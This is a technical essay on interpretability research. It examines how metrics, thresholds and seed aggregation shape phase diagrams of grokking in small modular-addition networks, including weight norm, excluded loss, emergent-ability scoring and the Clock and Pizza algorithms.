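| Sum of squared weights | Rises to a peak | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

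### A sweep that stops at epoch 8,000

If this run were one cell in a sweep and the researcher stopped every run at epoch 8,000, the run would end 1,400 epochs before cleanup.

A map based on accuracy would label the cell "memorisation", as it would any grokking run that stops too early. Excluded loss has been rising for 6,600 epochs and is well above the training loss, so a map based on excluded loss would show a network that uses the Fourier algorithm. The weight norm has passed its peak but has not yet fallen steeply. The cell would count as generalising with a threshold just below the peak, and as memorising with one near the final value.

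I would not call any of these measurements wrong.

Accuracy measures how well the network does on new pairs, while excluded loss indicates what it uses to answer the pairs it was trained on. At epoch 8,000 the network has both a memorised table and a working part of the Fourier circuit, and the table still interferes with its answers on new pairs.

All the measures agree on this cell's label by epoch 14,000, so stopping later would remove the disagreement here, but other cells may need longer. In four more runs that differed only in their seeds, memorisation again ended at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied.

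Weight decay has a larger effect. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) trained the same kind of transformer with many weight decays and found that the time to generalise was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay. If that rule holds exactly, doubling the weight decay in the main run would complete cleanup by epoch 7,000, and halving it would delay the start of cleanup to epoch 18,800. A map would then have a boundary between weight decays of 1 and 2 at epoch 8,000, and between 0.5 and 1 at epoch 16,000. The boundary would reflect how fast the networks learn, even if they all end up with the same algorithm.

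### Every network has its own frequencies

Excluded loss seems the best of these measures for mapping mechanisms, because it is computed by intervening on a known circuit. But it was designed for one run, and a sweep raises new problems.

The key frequencies differ between runs. The networks trained from the four extra seeds each used three or four frequencies, and one used 40, 44 and 53, none of which is a key frequency of the main run. Removing the main run's five frequencies from that network should have almost no effect, so its excluded loss would stay close to its training loss, and a network that had finished learning the Fourier algorithm would look like one that was memorising.

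Nanda and colleagues avoided this by finding the frequencies separately for each run. They applied a Fourier transform to the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits in the final network, and took the frequencies with non-trivial coefficients. They then used these frequencies to analyze earlier checkpoints, which is reasonable for studying how a known circuit developed. A sweep that stops at epoch 8,000 has no later network, so the researcher has to read the frequencies from a matrix that is not yet sparse and decide which coefficients count as non-trivial.

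A run that never generalises may have no key frequencies, which would leave excluded loss undefined. This is an inference from how the measure works, but it matters because such runs fill one side of the map. The researcher could still remove the five largest frequencies. It would then be sensible to remove five random frequencies as a comparison, since the largest components of any network are likely to matter somewhat more than average.

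Nanda and colleagues mention a version that needs no list of key frequencies. It removes each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and takes the highest resulting loss, and they found its curves broadly similar. Across a sweep, though, its value probably depends on how many frequencies a network uses. One of their networks, trained on 80% of the pairs, had two key frequencies, and another, trained on 50%, had five. Removing one of two frequencies should raise the loss more than removing one of five, so the measure could change with the fraction of pairs used for training even if the algorithm stays the same.

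The size of the ordinary excluded loss is also hard to interpret. The four extra networks all use the Fourier algorithm, but when the team removed all their key frequencies, the losses ranged from 6.5 to 11, compared with 4.7 for random guessing. A loss of 11 therefore doesn't indicate a more complete circuit than a loss of 6.5. The measure works better as a test of whether a network relies on these frequencies than as a scale. It also doesn't show whether two networks combine their frequencies in the same way, which is a separate dispute.

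Fourier sparsity is easier to carry over because the Gini coefficient needs no list of frequencies, but it fails when the method of regularisation changes. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, and two of the resulting networks had test losses below 10⁻⁸. Waves at their key frequencies explained 86% and 89% of the variance in their logits. Yet the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only about 0.25, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the one-layer networks trained with weight decay and larger training sets. A threshold of 0.5 would put these two groups in different phases, despite evidence that both use a Fourier algorithm.

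### The case for weight norm

Weight norm avoids all these difficulties because it has the same definition for every network and task, and researchers can measure it without first understanding the circuit.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also had a theory of why the weight norm should matter. They fixed the norm at a series of values and, at each one, trained the network to the lowest training loss it could reach. The training loss, plotted against the norm, was L-shaped. It was high when the weights were too small to fit the data and near zero above some point. The test loss was U-shaped and lowest in a zone around a norm w_c. Networks with norms above that zone could fit the training data without generalising.

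This gives a simple account of grokking. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits its training examples. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm,

w(t) ≈ w₀ exp(−γt),

where w₀ is the starting norm and γ is the weight decay. The network reaches the good zone after a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, which explains why halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay.

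Several experiments fit this account. In a small task where one network learned to imitate another, networks whose initial weights were half the standard size generalised quickly at every weight decay tested. Networks whose initial weights were twice the standard size failed to generalise without weight decay, grokked with a little of it, and generalised faster with more. In the modular addition transformer, the weight norm peaked during overfitting and then fell below its initial value as the network generalised.

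In the most persuasive experiment, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark held the transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual initial value throughout training, and training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This is good evidence that the norm affects the delay in generalisation. But the norm was a control parameter in this experiment, and it could not have served as an order parameter because it was the same before and after the network learned to generalise.

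The theory itself also suggests that a weight-norm threshold separating the two kinds of network at one data size may fail at another. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the zone of good norms widened with more training data.

### Generalising while the norm rises

A falling weight norm is not necessary for grokking, so it may be less useful as a sign of it. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-layer network that grokked addition modulo 23 while its norm increased. The network was trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

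They explain grokking by how much the network's features change. In lazy training, the network fits its examples while its features stay close to their random starting values, so it behaves like a linear model built on those features. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. On this view, grokking happens when a network first fits the training data lazily and only later learns features that generalise.

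Large initial weights make training lazier, which would explain the results in *Omnigrok*. Making training lazier in another way can test this explanation. Kumar and colleagues left the initial weights alone and multiplied the network's output by a constant α, adjusting the learning rate to match. A large α lengthened the delay and a small α removed it. These effects appeared on MNIST, where Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had induced grokking with large weights, and on the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where the delay almost vanished at α = 0.15.

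In a two-layer network, the amount of feature learning depended roughly on α times the square of the initial weight scale. Doubling the initial weights and dividing α by four should therefore leave feature learning about the same. The two networks would start with weight norms that differ by a factor of two but learn in much the same way.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, challenged the same link by changing the penalty. They trained a network on addition modulo 97 and replaced weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The network still generalised after a delay, and a weaker penalty still meant a longer delay, but the usual weight norm grew. A penalty that favours low-rank weight matrices had the same effect on the delay.

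This seems to conflict with the results of Nanda and colleagues, who found no grokking with an ℓ1 penalty in their transformer. They suspected that the penalty interferes with the Fourier algorithm by concentrating the computation in a few neurons. The penalty may also have been too strong. They tried coefficients of 1, 10 and 100, while the theory of Notsawo and colleagues applies to weak penalties, and a strong one can stop a network from fitting its training data. The architectures differ too, so the conflict remains unresolved.

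A further objection is that rounding errors may explain why networks fail to grok without weight decay. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without some form of regularisation, and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that no Fourier circuit formed. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces such failures to rounding in softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Once the right answer's logit is far enough above the others, the computer rounds that answer's probability to exactly 1 and learning stops. With a modified softmax that avoids this rounding, networks grokked on common test tasks without regularisation and without the usual rapid fall in norm.

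Weight decay is still relevant to grokking. Kumar and colleagues accept that it can amplify grokking, perhaps by pushing a network out of lazy training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes earlier findings that, without weight decay, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and grokking as widely observed, but the causal relationship as unclear. However, the counterexamples show that networks can generalise while their norm rises, so a high norm on a phase diagram doesn't identify a memorising network.

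### A low norm and the wrong answer

A low norm doesn't identify a generalising network either. Notsawo and colleagues showed this with an example they call "grokking without understanding", in which a model has to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from too few measurements. With weight decay alone and large initial weights, the norm fell and the error relative to the true list dropped abruptly, much as in grokking, but the model never found the right list.

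A case with two unknowns shows why. Suppose the true values are (0, 1) and the only measurement is a₁ + 2a₂ = 2. Many pairs fit this measurement, and weight decay favours the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0.4, 0.8). Its sum of squares is 0.8, compared with 1 for the true pair. An ℓ1 penalty favours the pair with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is the true pair, with a sum of 1 compared with 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8). So whether a small norm is a good sign depends on whether the correct solution has a small norm.

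### When weight decay is the axis

Weight norm is an especially poor classifier when the sweep varies weight decay. AdamW, the optimiser in the modular addition experiments, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ at each step, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay. This happens whether or not the network's mechanism changes.

Suppose two networks have both memorised their training data and have a weight norm of 50. The learning rate is 0.001, and the gradient of the training loss is small enough to ignore for the next 500 steps. Over those steps, the norm falls to about 48 with a weight decay of 0.1 and to about 30 with a weight decay of 1. A threshold of 40 would put the networks in different phases, although both still use the table they memorised. The norm eventually stops shrinking when the gradient of the training loss balances the weight decay, which should happen at a smaller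 norm when weight decay is stronger.

The weight norm can differ between networks that compute the same function. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling all the weights and biases going into the hidden neurons and halving all the weights coming out leaves every output unchanged. If each layer originally contributed 100 to the sum of squares, and the biases are zero, the total rises from 200 to 425. Weight decay favours the more balanced version, so it can lower the norm without changing any output.

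The superposition sweep of Liu, Liu and Gore had the same difficulty. In a modular addition sweep, a researcher can partly avoid it by comparing norms only between runs with the same weight decay. Comparing runs with different weight decay requires a measure that weight decay doesn't change directly, such as whether removing a network's own key frequencies destroys its training performance.

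## Can the metric or the threshold create a sharp boundary?

A threshold on weight norm, or on any other continuous measurement, can put two memorising networks in different phases. A gradual change can also look sharp even without a threshold, if the metric responds steeply to what is changing inside the network. The two effects often occur together, but a researcher has to check for them separately.

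### When every step has to be right

If a task takes ten steps and a network gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, the network completes the whole task with probability q¹⁰.

| Success at each step, q | Success on the whole task, q¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If q rises steadily along a sweep, full success stays close to zero for most of the way, then climbs from 10% to 90% as q goes from 0.79 to 0.99. On the plot, the network appears to acquire an ability suddenly, although it improved at the same rate throughout.

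A longer task makes the curve steeper. With 100 steps, it climbs from 10% to 90% between q = 0.977 and q = 0.999. Comparing several task sizes to look for a sharp transition can therefore mislead, because the sharpening could come entirely from the scoring rule.

The metric can also hide a real jump. If q jumped from 0.2 to 0.5 at some setting, the rate of full success would rise from about one in ten million to about one in a thousand, and both would look like zero on a linear plot.

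The answer to a modular addition problem is a single symbol, so there are no per-step accuracies to multiply. Accuracy can still rise steeply, because a network gets an example right only if the correct answer has the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit. If the average margin on held-out pairs rises steadily from −1 to 1 across a sweep, and the margins within each network are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% within about 13% of the sweep. Plotting the average margin instead would show the steady rise.

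### A ramp cut at one half

Suppose a measurement without this problem rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 along the axis, and runs with different seeds scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.02. A researcher puts a network in phase B if its value is above 0.5, and in phase A otherwise.

At 0.45 on the axis, a run has to score 2.5 standard deviations above the average to count as phase B, and fewer than 1% of runs do. At 0.55, more than 99% of runs count as phase B. The share rises from 10% to 90% between 0.474 and 0.526, about 5% of the axis. A sweep with ten settings (0.05, 0.15 and so on) has no setting in that range, so its map shows a sharp edge between 0.45 and 0.55.

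For a straight ramp with normally distributed noise, the width of this zone is about

2.56 × s / g,

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and g is the slope of the measurement. If s were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the zone would cover half the axis. So the sharpness of the edge depends partly on how reproducible the runs are, and a very reproducible experiment can produce a sharp map of a gradual change.

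Moving the threshold to 0.7 moves the boundary to 0.7 on the axis, where it is just as sharp. Varying the threshold can therefore help reveal a gradual ramp. If the measurement jumped from 0.05 to 0.95 at the midpoint, thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would all put the boundary in the same place. A steep but smooth change would nearly pass this test too, so passing it doesn't establish a transition.

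Colouring each cell by the majority label across seeds, a common way to tidy a map, makes the boundary look sharper than it is. If a researcher does this with nine seeds at every setting, the zone in which the label is uncertain shrinks from 5% of the axis to about 2%. More seeds would shrink it further, although the networks are no different. The map shows two solid colours even though the share of runs in phase B is 31% at 0.49 on the axis and 69% at 0.51.

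Google's PAIR research group trained nine models at each setting of a grokking sweep with over a thousand models, because training is noisy. Repeats like these are valuable as long as the reader can see how much they differ. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), a study of a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, instead reports the share of runs that grok. A rate shows disagreement between seeds, which a single label hides. But it still counts runs that pass a threshold, so on the ramp it would climb just as steeply as the share of runs in phase B.

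A fitted boundary line leaves out even more. With enough runs, a researcher could report that the boundary lies at 0.500 ± 0.002. This small error means only that the researcher knows precisely where the ramp crosses the threshold, and it is not evidence of a sharp change.

In a sweep with two axes, the boundary is a contour line of the measurement. If the measurement is the average of the two coordinates x and y, a threshold of 0.5 gives the line x + y = 1 and a threshold of 0.7 gives x + y = 1.4. Both lines are straight, as is every contour of a measurement that changes at a constant rate along each axis. A boundary that follows a simple formula is therefore not evidence that anything special happens there.

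The scale of the axis can also make a change look sharp. Suppose a measurement rises from 0 to 1 as weight decay goes from 0.1 to 1. On a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 100, the rise takes up a sixth of the plot's width. On a linear axis from 0 to 100, it takes up less than 1% and looks abrupt.

### The four-phase grokking diagram

The four labels on the grokking diagram of Liu and colleagues depend entirely on thresholds, which amount to three tests for each run.

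| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-out accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two is under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

Most of Liu and colleagues' maps varied the learning rate and weight decay of the decoder, the part of the network that turns its representations of the numbers into an answer. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation on these maps. They took this to suggest that grokking is an undesirable phase caused by badly tuned settings.

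The order of the phases is weaker evidence than it looks. If networks all fit their training examples early and differ only in how much longer they take to generalise, their labels depend only on that delay. A delay under 1,000 steps is labelled comprehension, a longer one that fits within the budget is labelled grokking, and one that doesn't fit is labelled memorisation. Any setting that gradually lengthens the delay will therefore produce the three labels in this order, even if nothing changes abruptly.

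Two published runs show how much the labels depend on the cut-offs. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides checkpoints of two one-layer transformers that both ended with perfect accuracy on training and test pairs. The network for modulus 53 passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 93 and 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637. The network for modulus 113 passed the same thresholds at epochs 136 and 10,017. Applying Liu and colleagues' rule to these results, with epochs in place of steps, gives the following labels.

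| Permitted delay | Training stops at | Modulus 53 | Modulus 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | Grokking | Grokking |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | Comprehension | Grokking |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | Comprehension | Comprehension |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | Grokking | Memorisation |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Memorisation | Memorisation |

On a full map, a longer budget would move the border between memorisation and grokking into the memorisation region, and a longer permitted delay would move the border between grokking and comprehension into the grokking region.

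Some evidence suggests that this matters for the original maps. Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) tried to reproduce them in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*. They succeeded for the small arithmetic task, but on MNIST they argued that the networks in the original memorisation region were grokking with an even longer delay. They also tried a wider range of settings, found another region of memorisation, and proposed smooth phase diagrams instead of solid blocks.

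Liu and colleagues also used a different threshold for the MNIST map, requiring only 60% held-out accuracy for a run to count as comprehension or grokking. An MNIST network that levelled off at 75% would count as generalising on that map but as memorising under the 90% rule.

On the addition maps, a network had to get every held-out sum right to pass the 90% mark. The task had 55 different sums, 45 for training and 10 held out, and accuracy on ten sums can't fall between 90% and 100%. If the rule had been "at least 90%", nine correct sums would have been enough, and one sum could change the colour of a cell.

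### Slow networks and stuck networks

Some networks may never generalise, however long they train. Liu and colleagues proposed a theory of when this happens. Their small network adds the vectors that represent two numbers and passes the result to a decoder. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also get 5 + 9 right. Training examples push the vectors towards such equalities. With enough examples, the only arrangement that satisfies them all is an evenly spaced line, which gives the right answer to every sum.

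The theory also predicts that the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/(λη), where η is the learning rate of the vectors and λ depends on the training examples. For addition with ten numbers, λ was usually zero when the training set contained less than about 40% of the sums. Above that, λ rose on average with more data. When λ is zero, the examples leave the arrangement undetermined, so more training wouldn't help.

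In one run that Liu and colleagues plotted, the line formed after about 3/(λη) steps. If this held generally, with η = 0.001, 100,000 steps would be enough for networks with λ above 0.03, and a million steps for those with λ above 0.003. Training for longer would move the boundary closer to the 40% mark but never past it. A boundary at λ = 0.03 therefore results from the number of training steps, unlike one at λ = 0, which would result from the task and the data.

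This theory does not explain the memorisation region on the four-phase maps, however. The networks there trained on 45 of the 55 sums, or 82%, far more than the theory requires. Liu and colleagues think these networks failed to generalise because the decoder learned too fast for good representations to form, but their theory leaves out the decoder. So we can't use it to tell whether the networks were stuck or just slow to generalise.

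The statistic used to summarize results across seeds can also move a critical point. For addition, Liu and colleagues plotted the median of several seeds. For a permutation task, they plotted the best of eleven and found the transition at about 50% of the data. Suppose that, of eleven seeds, one succeeds with 50% of the data and six succeed with 60%. The transition would be at 50% if they plotted the best seed and at 60% if they plotted the median.

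### The same labels with other rules

Tian and colleagues' version of the diagram replaces the limit on the delay with a 50% limit on held-out accuracy when a network fits its training examples. A network that had 49% held-out accuracy at that point and reached 95% ten steps later would count as grokking, while one that had 51% and took another 100,000 steps to reach 95% would count as comprehension. A rule based on the length of the delay would swap the two labels.

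The training budget also varied between maps, from 150,000 epochs on the smallest table to 2,000 on the largest. Larger tables have more updates per epoch, but the total still fell from 150,000 updates to about 62,000. The smaller budget can't explain why comprehension became more common as the table grew, because it gives networks less time to generalise. But it could explain some of the confusion at large sizes. A network that needed 80,000 updates to fit its training examples would count as confused on the largest table, even if it would have counted as memorising after 150,000 updates.

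Extra training can move a network out of the generalising region. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on part of MNIST and a transformer on modular addition for far longer than usual. Both generalised, but their test accuracy later fell back to chance. Liu and colleagues recorded when a network first passed each threshold, so a later collapse wouldn't change its label, but Tian and colleagues used final accuracy, so the same collapse would change the label from grokking to memorisation.

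### Are emergent abilities an artefact of the metric?

Large language model researchers have had a similar argument since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the apparent jumps come from the nonlinear or discontinuous metrics that researchers choose, rather than from a fundamental change in larger models. In the ten-step task, if accuracy on each step improves smoothly with model size but the test gives credit only for a complete answer, the score can stay near zero for small models and then rise quickly. With a metric that gives partial credit, the same models would show steady progress.

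Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on twelve sets of questions. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts its training text, rather than against model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size.

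On eight of the twelve sets, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), averaged over questions, so lower is better. The tipping point appeared in about the same place with both metrics.

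The Brier score did improve before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues pointed out that this need not mean the model had learned any answers, so the improvement does not necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues. Suppose a model answering four-option questions always puts all its probability on option A. It is right a quarter of the time, with a score of 0, and wrong the rest of the time, with a score of 2, so its average is 1.5. If it instead gives every option a probability of 1/4, its average halves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. A continuous metric can therefore improve because of something other than the ability being studied.

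I think this reply refutes the claim that the metric alone explains every tipping point, but the comparison of metrics used only the multiple-choice exams. An artefact of the ten-step kind is most likely in word problems, because they need several correct steps in a row.

Du and colleagues also found a change of slope rather than a jump. Performance was flat and then climbed gradually, and their formal definition requires only that performance be at chance above some loss and improve below it. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly disputed abruptness. A metric can exaggerate how abruptly an ability appears even when the ability has a real starting point.

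Even the starting point could be less definite than it looks. Suppose a model's advantage over guessing triples each time the loss falls by 0.1, and is 9 percentage points at a loss of 2.0. It is then 3 points at 2.1, 1 point at 2.2 and 0.3 points at 2.3. This curve has no special point, but on a plot it would seem to rise above chance at a loss of around 2.2.

Later work looks beyond the choice of metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) accepts that hard thresholds can create apparent breakthroughs, but reports that results from different seeds still formed clusters under a continuous score. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, because emergence concerns behaviour of the whole network that can't be derived from its individual neurons. Emergence in that sense doesn't require a sharp change,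 so it doesn't help locate a boundary. Zhao (2026) sensibly discusses jumps created by metrics in the same chapter as finite-size scaling, since a curve that stays steep under a continuous metric could still be a crossover.

### What a continuous metric leaves open

For a training-condition sweep, the debate supports plotting a continuous measurement for every run before colouring the map, and checking whether the boundary is still there. This removes one artefact but doesn't identify which mechanism the networks use. Researchers still need a cut-off to turn the measurement into labels, as with the scores that separate the "Clock" and "Pizza" algorithms for modular addition.

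A lookup table can produce a misleading result even with a continuous metric. Imagine a network that memorises its training pairs, treats a + b and b + a as the same question, and gives every answer equal probability when it has seen neither. If a random fraction f of the table is in the training set, the network has also seen the mirror image of about a fraction f of the held-out pairs. With modulus p, and ignoring pairs such as 3 + 3, the average probability it gives to the correct held-out answer is

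f + (1 − f)/p.

For p = 113, the measurement is 0.31 when a fraction f = 0.3 of the table is in the training set, and 0.95 when f = 0.95. It rises linearly with f. With a threshold of 0.9, a map would show these networks changing from memorisation to generalisation at about f = 0.9, although they all look their answers up.

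## Do networks with different scores use different mechanisms?

Accuracy can't distinguish between networks that all answer perfectly, so a phase diagram of them needs a different measure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew such a diagram for transformers that add modulo 59, keeping only those that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. They argued that these networks use at least two algorithms, which they named the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock is the Fourier algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. Zhong, Liu and colleagues defined two scores to tell the algorithms apart and mapped where each algorithm arises.

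In 2025, other researchers examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as typical examples and concluded that both use the same algorithm. The case is therefore an unusually complete test of whether an order parameter measures what its name suggests.

### Adding angles or averaging points

Both algorithms place the numbers on circles, with the number a at angle wa, where w is now 2πk/59. The Clock then adds the angles, and each circle contributes cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit for answer c. Adding angles requires multiplication, which attention can perform because it scales one vector by a weight that can depend on another.

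The Pizza doesn't need to multiply. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of the line depends only on a + b. To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values. The logit becomes

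|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| makes the Pizza weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't use the midpoint to distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. When p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. With k = 1, the correct answer to 0 + 29 gets a logit of 0.03, while the correct answer to 5 + 5 gets 1.

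A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the published Pizza network, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in a transformer with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight, and the Clock in a standard transformer with learned attention. Their best evidence that the two differ comes from removing everything from the embeddings except one circle. The Pizza's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the Clock's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. After this intervention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

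### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned these observations into two scores. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to changes in the vectors Eₐ and E_b that represent the two inputs. If Q is the logit for answer c, the score is

s = average of sim(∂Q/∂Eₐ, ∂Q/∂E_b),

where sim is cosine similarity and the average runs over 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

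A network that uses only the sum of the two vectors responds the same way to a change in either, so it scores 1. For a Clock with one circle, differentiating the logit shows that the angle between the two gradients is w(a − b). The cosine of this angle averages zero over all pairs, so an ideal Clock scores 0.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logit L(a, b) that the network gives to the correct answer. It is

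q = (1/p) Σ_d std(L for pairs with a − b = d) / std(L for all pairs),

where std is the standard deviation and d runs over all p possible differences. In an ideal Pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the top of the fraction is zero.

| Score | Ideal Pizza | Published Pizza | Published Clock | Ideal Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
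| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | Undefined |

The last entry follows from the formulas. An ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so both standard deviations are zero. The distance irrelevance of a real Clock therefore depends on its imperfections but not on their size. A network whose correct logits range from 19.9 to 20.1 can have the same score as one whose correct logits range from 10 to 30.

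If the spread is the same for every difference, a score of q means that a − b explains a share 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits. This share is 97% for the published Pizza network and 28% for the published Clock network, so even the Clock's logits depend somewhat on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for the Pizza, and high gradient symmetricity as a reason to rule out the Clock. Both rules are reasonable, but neither shows that a network uses the Clock. High distance irrelevance could also come from a third algorithm whose logits don't depend on a − b.

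Zhong and colleagues tested a network without attention that receives the two vectors side by side instead of added together. It tended to have very high distance irrelevance, and its logits looked similar to a Clock's but not the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in networks that also receive the two numbers side by side. They used the earlier paper's cut-off of 0.6 and concluded that none of these networks was a Pizza.

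Sager and colleagues didn't rely on that score alone, because the two formulas are hard to tell apart by how well they fit. The Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in an artificial set of Pizza logits, and the Pizza formula explains as much in a set of Clock logits. They therefore measured how much the Pizza formula added to a fit that already included the Clock formula. It explained at most another 0.12% of the variance in their networks, compared with another 19% in artificial Pizza logits. This is good evidence that these networks aren't Pizzas. They also have no attention, so they can't be Clocks that multiply through attention.

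### The map of attention rate and width

To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues varied how much of its learned attention a network could use. They replaced each attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is standard. They trained one-layer transformers at random attention rates, first with a width of 128 and then with random widths from 32 to 512. Each point on the map is one run.

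Pizzas dominated at low attention rates and Clocks at high ones. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, which favours the Pizza. They used this trend to look for a Pizza with standard attention in transformers of width 1,024. After several tries they found one, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This result supports the trend, but we can't infer how common such Pizzas are from a single network picked from several attempts.

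The boundary on the map is a line fitted by logistic regression, which needs a yes-or-no label for every run. Zhong and colleagues labelled runs by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. They also say that Pizzas typically have a distance irrelevance between 0 and 0.4, and Clocks between 0.4 and 1. A network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 is a typical Clock by that description but falls on the Pizza side of the 0.6 cutoff. If its gradient symmetricity were 90%, it would fall on the Clock side of the 98% cutoff, even though 90% is much closer to the ideal Pizza than to the ideal Clock.

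As with any thresholded map, the line isn't evidence of a sharp change. It isn't evidence of a straight boundary either, because ordinary logistic regression on two variables always produces a straight line.

The attention rate also directly affects gradient symmetricity. At α = 0, the network combines the two numbers by adding their vectors, apart from a side path that carries one of them past the attention step. Its gradients are then almost certain to be symmetric, whatever the later layers do with the sum. Weight norm has the same problem in a sweep over weight decay. Distance irrelevance is less directly tied to the attention rate. In a separate experiment with networks that only add the two vectors, those with one hidden layer had a higher distance irrelevance than those with an extra linear layer.

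### The networks left off the map

The map includes only networks whose embeddings form circles. Zhong and colleagues measured this with circularity, which they computed from the first four principal components of the embeddings (the four directions along which the embeddings vary most). For each component, they found the largest share of its power at any single frequency, then averaged the four shares. They kept networks with a circularity of at least 99.5%.

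This test is strict enough to exclude a network in which three components are perfect waves and the fourth has 97% of its power at one frequency, which gives a circularity of 99.25%. A map of "Clock or Pizza" therefore describes only the networks that passed, which were 34.31% of the one-layer transformers and 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. The plots are noisier when they include the other one-layer networks.

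Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that a network with ordinary circles can produce an odd-looking plot when the principal components plotted have different frequencies. In a network trained on addition modulo 91, two components with the same frequency formed a circle when plotted against each other, while two with different frequencies formed a more complicated curve.

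This explains the plots better than it explains why some networks fail the filter. A component that is a pure wave counts as fully circular whatever the other components are, so a network can fail only if some of its components mix frequencies. Ordinary circles can also produce mixed components. If two circles have the same size, principal component analysis may not separate them, and can return components that are half one frequency and half the other, each with a share of only 50%. Some of the missing networks could therefore be Clocks or Pizzas with circles of similar size.

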